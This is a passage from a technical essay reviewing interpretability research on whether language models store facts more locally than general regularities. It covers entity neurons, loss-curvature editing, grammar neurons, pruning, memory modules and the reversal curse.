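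Nanda and his colleagues found that the lookup was spread over five layers, and they could not trace it to specific neurons or even to a single layer. Their experiments ruled out the simplest explanation, that particular neurons respond when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and directly output all the facts the model has stored about him. According to Nanda, the layers build on one another rather than holding independent copies of the fact, and cutting the connections between them breaks the recall.

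Nanda and colleagues had expected something like this because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. They guess that models like GPT-3 store more facts than they have neurons, in which case most facts cannot have a dedicated neuron. They also argue that pure memorization gives little reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps, since no general rule links the letters of a name to a sport.

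The weights that produce the fact are hard to disentangle, but the result is easy for the rest of the network to use. After layer 6, a weighted sum of the activations at the athlete's name is enough to recover the sport.

Nanda has since proposed that ROME succeeds by inserting a new, "louder" fact that overrides the old one without editing it. This would explain why the method works at so many layers.

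### A neuron for Barack Obama

The best recent evidence for compact storage comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to the old idea in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond to one's grandmother. The researchers looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently whenever a prompt mentions a particular person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ranked all the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and the top-ranked neuron was almost always in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

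The neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons they checked in this way, 131 passed. They then replaced the name in a question with an X, gave the X the average representation of an entity, and activated one entity's neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron.

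These numbers have limitations. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output rather than just silencing it. In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. The effects were also much weaker and less consistent in most of the other models they tried. Some neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity, since the same neuron ranked first for both Troy and Helen of Troy. However, most of the misspellings of Obama's name they tried led to the same neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several languages also shared one, so these neurons aren't simply responding to one string of letters.

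Even taken at face value, an entity cell does not itself store the facts about its entity. The Obama neuron affects what the model says about Obama's wife, party and birthplace, and one activation cannot contain all of those answers. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points, somewhat like names in an index, to factual circuits that are themselves distributed.

The location of those entries seems to depend on the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* focuses on feed-forward layers, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, facts are more concentrated in attention than in the feed-forward layers. This would fit the index analogy if Qwen's feed-forward neurons identify the entity and attention supplies much of the rest, but nobody has shown that this reconciles the two findings.

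### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues measured how many layers a model needs to recall a fact. They gave 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", to each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They froze the activations at the subject's name from a certain layer upward and looked for the earliest layer where freezing could start with the model still answering correctly. The average was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, so later processing of the name is usually unnecessary.

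They then looked for sets of layers in which every layer was needed to produce the answer. They passed the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers and filled the others with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need the skipped layers. These minimal paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial representation of the name as a step. In Llama, 33.1% of the paths skipped at least one layer along the way, compared with 78.6% in Qwen.

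When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup paths were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search covers only a fraction of the possible combinations, so more paths probably exist. They do not know whether a model ever uses the backups when nobody is interfering with it.

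The experiment is evidence against a single layer holding a fact, but it does not rule out storage in small clusters of neurons. A layer on a path may convert information into a usable form without storing any of it. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has around 200 million weights, so a fact that needs five layers could still depend on a few neurons in each.

### The same fact in different kinds of question

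In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked at the finer scale of individual neurons and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). They asked whether a model uses the same neurons and heads to answer "What is the capital of France?", to choose Paris from a list, and to judge whether "The capital city of France is Paris" is true.

For each combination of a fact and a question format, a program was trained to pick out a small set of the network's parts. Switching these parts off had to stop the network from answering correctly. Copying their normal activations into a prompt with a word such as "France" blanked out had to restore the correct answer. Neither change was supposed to affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

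The program found such sets in all four models that Elhelo and colleagues examined. With countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, for example, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on everything else they checked changed by no more than 8%. In the main experiment, they did not allow the sets for one fact to share any parts. When they dropped this rule, the sets for two formats still had only 5% of their combined neurons in common on average, though this was more than the 0.4% expected by chance.

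This is evidence that specific, fairly small groups of neurons matter for specific facts, which is closer to clustering than anything in *Fact Finding*. But a single fact has several such groups, and which one matters depends on the form of the question. The method may also exaggerate how separate the groups are. It penalizes any set that affects other question formats, so it could miss neurons that all the formats share. That might be why removing a set sometimes reduced accuracy by only 29%.

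Elhelo and colleagues also followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model had a single store, it should be able to recall a fact in every format it has learned once it can recall that fact in one of them. In 47.9% of the cases they tested, the model could not recall the fact in a second format by the expected point in training. This is weaker evidence against a single store than it seems, because they counted a format as learned once the model could reliably recall a quarter of the facts in it. A model at that stage will fail on many facts because it is still bad at the format.

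Letting a model reason before answering partly makes up for the loss of the set for a question's own format. In one test with Gemma-2-9B, removing that set cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing another format's set did more harm when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly, so reasoning seems to let a model retrieve a fact in more than one way.

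### Do related facts lie together?

"Clustered" could also mean that related facts are stored near one another, even if each fact is spread out. Burger, Hu and Le (2024) tested this in *Beyond Individual Facts* with about 120,000 facts in 34 categories. Some categories follow biological classification, from the American crow to birds to animals. Others cover parts of a whole, such as the organ systems of the body or the systems of a car. Burger and colleagues ran causal tracing on the facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly, then ranked the layers by importance for each category and compared the rankings.

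The rankings for the bird categories had an average correlation of 0.82 with each other, and those for the dog categories 0.76. The correlation between either group and a baseline of miscellaneous facts, mostly about places, people and companies, was only 0.11. But organ systems and car systems, which are not closely related topics, had a correlation of 0.66, at least as high as the averages within those two groups (0.56 and 0.66). The rankings therefore seem more likely to reflect how the sentences were put together than what they were about, since OpenAI's models wrote all the category facts from similar instructions, whereas the baseline came from an existing dataset.

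The narrower categories did not have regions of their own either. The most important feed-forward layer was layer 5 for the American crow, layer 4 for the crow genus and layer 16 for the crow family. The study compared whole layers, so it could have missed groupings of neurons within a layer.

Dai and colleagues found some overlap between the neurons for different facts, but it depended on the relation rather than the topic. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of their four or so neurons, while facts with different relations shared almost none. The relation between a country and its capital is a general pattern, so the shared neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with either country.

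### What "clustered" can mean

These results best fit the claim that a distinctive fact comes with a strong cue, its name, which reliably triggers the right computation wherever in the network the parts of that computation are. Luo and colleagues have good grounds for tying facts to particular names, but it doesn't follow that a fact is stored in a cluster in the weights. A strong cue can also lead to knowledge that is spread over several layers and that the network can reach by more than one path.

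This also makes the access claim harder to defend. Pythia's knowledge of who plays basketball is spread across five layers, and a specialist team could not disentangle it, yet the model retrieves it easily. Diffuse storage alone evidently does not prevent recall, although models do sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored.

Basic concepts may be harder to retrieve simply because questions about them lack a good cue. A description of a ball rolling behind a sofa contains no word that leads to object permanence the way "France" leads to "Paris". This would explain why facts are easier to retrieve even if the network stores both kinds of knowledge in the same way. The explanation is incomplete, though, because naming the concept in the prompt helped less on CoreCognition than describing it did.

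Even if facts are spread across a network, they could still be stored more locally than regularities. Testing this requires measuring both, for example by studying loss curvature (how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in a given direction) and the neurons that handle grammar.

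## Are regularities stored more diffusely than facts?

Facts are less tightly clustered than Luo and colleagues suppose, but regularities could be more diffuse still. Several groups have compared the two within the same network, mostly by damaging its weights and checking which abilities survive. When reading their results, it helps to distinguish how many inputs use a part of the network from how many weights it contains, because a part that every input uses can still be small.

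### Averaging the curvature

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured loss curvature along different directions in the weights, where a direction is a fixed pattern of small changes to many weights at once. If moving the weights along a direction barely affects the error, the curvature is low, and the model can probably do without whatever is stored along that direction.

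Earlier researchers found that memorized examples have high curvature, meaning that a small change to the model's weights makes it get them wrong. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, and in that average memorization is associated with low curvature.

Suppose a network processes 1,000 inputs, each of which relies on its own direction. The curvature along that direction is 100 for the input that uses it and zero for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. Suppose all 1,000 inputs also share one direction, with a curvature of 1 for each of them. The shared direction's average curvature is 1, ten times as high, even though each item-specific direction matters a hundred times more for the input that uses it.

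This counts against the claim in "Buried too deeply" that a basic concept never forms a distinguishable pattern, because small effects that point the same way in every sample add up, unlike large effects that point in different directions.

### Removing the low-curvature directions

Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a large model, because it takes a separate number for every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and, for each feed-forward weight matrix W they studied, recorded two things:

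1. The activations entering the matrix. These have main directions vⱼ, each with a number μⱼ that is large if inputs often activate that direction strongly.
2. The gradients at its output, which measure how much the error would change if the output changed slightly. These have main directions uᵢ, each with a number λᵢ that is large if the error is sensitive to changes along that direction.

The matrix is then a sum of simple terms, each connecting one input direction to one output direction:

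W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The curvature along a term is approximately λᵢμⱼ. It is high when inputs often use the connection and the error depends on it. The edit ranks the terms by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. Here are the values of λᵢμⱼ for a matrix with two directions on each side:

| | Input direction 1 (μ = 5) | Input direction 2 (μ = 1) |
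|---|---|---|
| Output direction 1 (λ = 4) | 20 | 4 |
| Output direction 2 (λ = 1) | 5 | 1 |

The total is 30. The term worth 20 is enough to keep 60% of that, so the edit deletes the other three.

Suppose the network with 1,000 inputs has 100 shared directions as well as its 1,000 item-specific ones. The total curvature is 100 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 200. Keeping 60% of it, or 120, preserves all 100 shared directions and only 200 of the item-specific ones.

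### What the model loses

The main experiments used OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public, which allowed Merullo and colleagues to find passages that it recites word for word. They edited three of its 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in two of the matrices in each. These are some of the scores before and after the edit, in percent:

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
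| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 75.1 | 73.1 | 97 |
| Everyday knowledge (WinoGrande) | 77.2 | 75.5 | 98 |
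| True/false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

After the edit, the model recited far less, did much worse at math, and lost between 14% and 26% of its score on tests of recalled facts. Its score dropped little when the question came with a text containing the answer, and its performance on logic stayed about the same or improved. The math errors were at least partly errors of calculation. On one problem about sheep, the model wrote the same steps before and after the edit, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but the edited version gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

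Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city barely changed, while accuracy on some of the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an older OLMo model with different training data.

This edit deletes the directions that don't stand out, so it should have destroyed regularities if the network stored them too thinly for any direction to stand out. Instead, it mostly destroyed item-specific knowledge. WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA are the closest of these tests to basic concepts, because they draw on everyday regularities that people seldom spell out. Guessing slightly inflates how much knowledge the model appears to keep on them, since WinoGrande has two options per question and CommonsenseQA has five. After correcting each accuracy a for the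 chance rate c with (a − c)/(1 − c), the model still kept about 94% of its knowledge on WinoGrande and 96% on CommonsenseQA.

None of the tests was about object permanence. The one most like a shell game describes people swapping objects, and the model has to say who ends up with what. With three objects, OLMo scored 34.8% before the edit and 37.2% after it, while guessing gives 33.3%. Because OLMo did little better than guessing even before the edit, these scores can't show how the edit affects its ability to do the task.

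Two results fit the dispersal hypothesis better. After the edit, accuracy at counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, and accuracy at judging whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. Number and place are both on Spelke's list of core systems. But these tasks usually involve adding up quantities or steps, and the edit damaged arithmetic generally, so these drops are weak evidence about the underlying concepts.

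A defender of the hypothesis could also argue that diffuse storage makes knowledge hard to damage. If reasoning relied a little on each of the 32 layers, damaging three of them would hardly affect it. Connectionists have long considered this resilience an advantage of distributed representations. The choice of layers is another reason for doubt, because Merullo and colleagues searched for settings that suppressed recitation while preserving general performance.

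This objection has merit, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the edited layers. Memorized passages activated the low-curvature directions there about 1.6 times as strongly as one set of open-book questions did, and arithmetic relied on those directions more than ordinary text did. So the tasks that survived the edit already relied less on the directions it removed.

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions, which might hold memorized sums or precise mechanisms that few inputs use. They describe memorized material as probably highly distributed, and a single direction in their analysis can involve every weight in a matrix. Their results support the idea that facts rely on structure that few other inputs use, which is part of what Luo and colleagues mean by a cluster. The results are also evidence that regularities have distinct structure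 of their own.

An experiment on images suggests that general knowledge can also become inaccessible when memorized answers override it. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorizing them. For these photographs, it gave the memorized label 81.6% of the time and the true label 10.5% of the time. After a similar edit, it gave the memorized label 3.5% of the time and the true label 66.5% of the time. The classifier must already have had the general knowledge to recognize most of these photographs. GPT-4o's mistake about the tapering bridge looks more like a memorized answer overriding a concept than a concept stored too diffusely to retrieve.

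### Grammar

Grammar allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can search for rules and facts with the same tools. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding fact neurons to grammatical agreement, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

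In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". Silencing this neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search hadn't used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together more than the grammatical rule.

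To compare rules with facts, Niu and colleagues measured how consistently different prompts depended on the same neurons. A score of 1 means that all the prompts had the same pattern of important neurons, and 0 means that their patterns had nothing in common. The ranges below cover several forms of agreement between determiners and nouns, and several dozen types of fact:

| Model | Agreement rules | Facts |
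|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |

In BERT and LLaMA-2, the scores for rules fall within the range for facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that rules and facts are about equally localized and suggest that the same mechanism may handle both. In GPT-2, however, the scores for agreement are all below the lowest score for facts, as we would expect if regularities were stored more diffusely. But GPT-2 is one small model from 2019, and the larger LLaMA-2 doesn't show the same difference.

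Both kinds of knowledge also extend well beyond the neurons the search identifies. When Niu and colleagues silenced the agreement neurons in BERT, they changed at most 5.2% of its choices. The comparison therefore covers only the most concentrated part of each kind of knowledge.

They also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "is" instead of "are" after "the authors". Other plural subjects, such as "the pilots", still took plural verbs. ROME ties each edit to a particular subject, so we would expect a narrow effect wherever the rule was stored. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule has no central location.

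Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, studied how attention heads contribute to 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, each of which has 144 heads. For each construction, they estimated a head's contribution by adding it to random selections of the other heads and averaging the change in accuracy. Related constructions tended to rely on the same heads. Removing the ten most important heads reduced accuracy substantially, and accuracy kept falling almost linearly as they removed more, so there was no sharp boundary between the heads that mattered and the rest.

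Grammar in these models is thus spread unevenly across more than one place, roughly as facts were in the previous experiments. The only sign that agreement rules are stored more diffusely than facts comes from GPT-2.

### Why networks learn broad patterns first

Theory also suggests that networks should learn widespread patterns well. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations of learning for a simple network with two layers of weights. In their example, the network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, and each of the four items has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

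The associations between items and properties break down into patterns. One separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and another separates trees from flowers. Each has a strength, s, which is greater if the pattern accounts for more of the data. Starting from very small random weights, the time the network needs to learn a pattern is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ depends on the speed of learning and ε is a small number for how weak the pattern is at the start. If ε is 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 2.1τ, and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ. So the network can tell animals from plants before it can tell a canary from a salmon. In between, it goes through a phase in which it gives some credence to salmon being able to fly.

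Saxe and colleagues also considered categories that noise hides from view. If a category consists of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, in a world of Nₒ items and N_f features, the network can learn it when

SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1,

where SNR (the signal-to-noise ratio) measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. Take 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1. A category of just 40 items sharing 40 features gives 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, which is enough. No single item has to make the category obvious.

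In this theory, the examples jointly reinforce the category. The trained network's mapping is a sum of patterns, each of the form s·uvᵀ, and the pattern that accounts for most of the data becomes the largest term. This agrees with the curvature results, where the structure shared by many inputs stands out.

However, the theory depends on the network receiving each item's properties as its training target, which gives it direct feedback on whether canaries can move. Predicting text seldom provides such feedback about hidden objects, so object permanence may be a weak pattern in text, with a small s, that a model would learn late or poorly.

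The mathematics also applies to linear networks, which are far simpler than transformers. However, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that patterns of word use produce hierarchies of concepts in language models, so this part of the theory may carry over to them.

### Shrinking the network

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that shrinking a model harmed recall of facts first. If regularities needed more of the network than facts do, shrinking should harm regularities first. They removed weights from models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured how many they could remove before accuracy dropped by more than 5% of its original value. They could remove 30% to 40% of the weights for questions that required recall, 50% to 60% when the prompt supplied a text with the answer,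 and 70% when the model had to follow a text that contradicted what it had learned.

The models could also learn simple mathematical functions from examples in the prompt with 60% of their weights removed. This alone doesn't prove that the ability needs few weights, because a network with a lot of redundancy could also survive the removal. But Jin and colleagues saw the same contrast when they compared separately trained models of different sizes. Small models learned to use the information in a prompt nearly as well as large ones, so the ability doesn't need many weights.

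Facts as a group clearly take up more room than regularities, but this may be only because there are so many of them. A million facts stored in ten weights each need ten million weights. A rule spread over a million weights needs a tenth as many, even though it is far more diffuse than any one fact. Shrinking a model shows how much total space a kind of knowledge needs, but the storage claim is about how widely each item is spread. Using information in a prompt is also a general skill that a model could have without understanding anything about physical objects.

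Adding parameters to mixture-of-experts models provides similar evidence. These models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, but use only a few for each token, so they can have far more parameters without much more computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. If reasoning were limited mainly by storage capacity, the extra parameters should have helped it more.

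### Giving facts a memory of their own

Some recent designs deliberately separate facts from general knowledge. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) combines a small main model with a large bank of extra weights. The team sorted 3.2 billion documents into a tree of topics, with 16 branches at each of four levels, and gave the topics their own blocks of weights. For any document, the system loads only the blocks for its topic. The main model trains on every document, while a block for one of the 65,536 narrowest topics trains on a tiny fraction of them.

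Pouransari and colleagues tested the design on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the elements that appear least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right. With extra blocks, which added about 10% to the parameters in use, it got 83%. They attribute the ordinary model's low score to forgetting. Every document changes the same weights, so thousands of unrelated documents gradually overwrite a rare fact before the model sees it again.

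This fits poorly with the idea that distinctive facts settle into their own clusters. If ordinary training already stored them in protected places, adding such places should have made little difference. But the bank is much larger than the part in use at any moment, so some of the improvement probably comes from having more storage. Widespread regularities are less likely to be forgotten because nearly every batch of documents reinforces them.

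*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to short, fixed sequences of words, such as names and stock phrases. Its module, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, uses the last few tokens to look up a list of numbers in a huge table, then adds them to the model's activations. A gate shrinks the numbers toward zero if they don't suit the context.

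A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram, a memory for fixed phrases, outperformed a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The memory thus helped reasoning at least as much as knowledge.

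Cheng and colleagues trace the improvement to the early layers. An ordinary transformer uses several of them to piece together a name from its tokens, as Nanda and his colleagues saw with athletes. When the table does this instead, the model can use those layers for other processing. The two kinds of knowledge therefore seem to compete for the same layers, even if they use different directions within them. Performance was best when the table was given 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and got worse when the table took much more from the experts.

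This competition for layers offers a different explanation of why a model recalls facts well but reasons badly. The model might store its general knowledge compactly and intact, but use so many layers to assemble names and phrases that too few remain to apply it.

### Physical concepts in video models

None of these studies located object permanence in a language model's weights. The most direct evidence about how networks represent physical concepts comes from video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in missing parts of videos. They used matched pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible clips, an object might vanish, a cube turn into a cone, or a moving object abruptly reverse.

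For each layer, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from the activations. In V-JEPA 2, the probes were little better than guessing in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The jump came at the same depth when the researchers looked only at the clips about object permanence. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined toward the output.

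The information was spread across many directions in the activations. The researchers removed the direction that a probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for the difference between possible and impossible events, and 40 to 50 for which way an object was moving. They also tried to change the motion that the activations represented. Adjusting the activations along one probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, but adjusting them along all the probes' directions reduced it to less than half a degree.

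So there is a real counterpart to the earlier example, in which one weighted sum recovers information spread over n units. Changing the information was much harder than reading it, which a defender of the dispersal hypothesis could point out, but a model only needs to read it to answer a question about a scene.

The probes measured activations, but the storage claim is about weights. Joseph and colleagues came closer to testing it when they prevented the attention heads around the jump from using nearby moments in the video. Accuracy at telling possible events from impossible ones fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying ordinary images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. Judging whether an event is possible therefore depends heavily on a limited group of layers, which is hard to reconcile with a concept spread thinly over the whole network.

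These networks may not have a concept of object permanence. An object vanishing in plain view causes an abrupt change, which a network could detect without representing anything as still there. Probes for detecting shuffled video frames improved at a similar depth, and that task requires no concept of hidden objects. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on these findings by altering the representations in VideoMAE while it runs. Such interventions could help show whether a network uses the information that a probe detects.

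A more direct test in language models would start with a model that can reliably solve text problems about hidden objects, which OLMo-2 7B probably could not. Researchers would remove low-curvature directions from every layer, not just three, and compare how much performance drops on those problems and on recalling facts. If networks store object permanence more diffusely than facts, with no directions that stand out, performance on the hidden-object problems should drop at least as much as performance on fact recall.

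## Can a model store a fact and still fail to recall it?

The access claim assumes that a model can encode something and still be unable to use it. This is hard to show for object permanence, because nobody has a good independent test of whether a model has encoded it. Facts are easier to test, because researchers can give the model a text it probably saw in training, cut off just before the answer, and see whether it supplies the answer. They can then ask for the same fact without providing the text.

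### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked 13 models ten questions about each fact and repeated each question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the article's opening, up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. To test knowledge, they left out the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different words, and two asked for the band that Paterson formed. (The other four questions were multiple-choice versions.)

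A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues then use two definitions:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions that include the article, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four of the questions that leave the article out.

Combining the two gives five profiles. These are the percentages of facts with each profile for two of the strongest models in the study:

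| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini could not recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. Thinking recovered more than half of these. Across all models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but at most about 20% of the facts a model had not encoded.

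Some gap was bound to appear, because the test for knowledge is stricter than the test for encoding. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and its results on different questions are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time, and all four questions 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. It would seem unable to recall about a third of what it had stored, even though every question was equally easy for it.

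Real results on the same fact are not fully independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. But GPT-5's scores suggest that the number of questions matters a lot. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they reversed it, but only 65% in both directions. Testing only in the original order would therefore put the share of encoded facts it failed to recall at 17% instead of 35%.

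The choice of a 50% pass mark matters less, since the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the mark to 99%. Rewording the questions made no significant difference either. The encoding test gives a model the article's opening, typically about 100 words long, which contains far more information than a question alone. The test therefore effectively measures what the model can recall with an excellent cue.

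### Recall in larger models

Calderon and colleagues also compared four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Errors here are facts that the model could not state correctly even with thinking.

| Parameters | Facts encoded | Encoding failures | Recall failures | Recall failures as a share of errors | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
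|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.3 | 85.2 | 13.0 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 42.9 | 56.7 | 28.9 | 34 | 24 |
| 12 billion | 63.8 | 35.3 | 32.8 | 48 | 37 |
| 27 billion | 76.4 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 58 | 47 |

Recall failures make up a growing share of the errors as models get larger, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access. But the last column shows that the smallest model could directly recall only 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the largest could recall 47%. The real improvement is probably greater, because the facts that only the larger models encode are likely to be harder. The share of recall failures grows mainly because encoding failures decrease faster.

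Facts, at least, were easier to retrieve in the larger models of this one family, which counts against Luo and colleagues' premise that knowledge gets harder to retrieve as a network grows.

### The reversal curse

Models often fail when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact, a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts in which a description came before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. The largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Smaller versions failed in the same way. But models have the logic needed to reverse a fact, since they can do it easily when the fact is in the prompt.

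Something similar happens with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it named their famous children 33% of the time.

The cause seems to be the way models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, this kind of training leaves the weights for the reverse link at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more text does not solve the problem, because a few facts come up very often and most rarely. Training on reversed text as well as the original does help.

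If the reverse link is missing from the weights, the problem is encoding rather than access. Calderon and colleagues think instead that the models have the link and cannot recall it, because the models in their study did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could choose from four answers. However, a model can use the direct link it learned to answer a reversed multiple-choice question. If one of the options is Love and Money, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether it is Paterson.

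Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had overcome the reversal curse by learning to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. One such model answered 86.4% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities, but its score fell to zero if training never hid the name or phrase that came first in the sentence. The activations for a fact and for its reversal were far apart, and a probe found no consistent linear relationship between them. The models seem to store the two directions separately, although a more complicated connection could exist.

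Whether the reversal curse is a failure to store or a failure to recall depends partly on whether "A is B" and "B is A" count as one fact. Either way, the failure depends on which direction the training text used, not on how widely the fact is spread through the weights.

### Facts learned from a single wording

The clearest evidence that a model can store a fact in an unusable form comes from an experiment with fictional biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the models about the other half.

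A model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five differently worded biographies per person, it answered 41%. When the sentence order also varied, it answered 96.6%. Larger models and longer training did not make up for the lack of variety.

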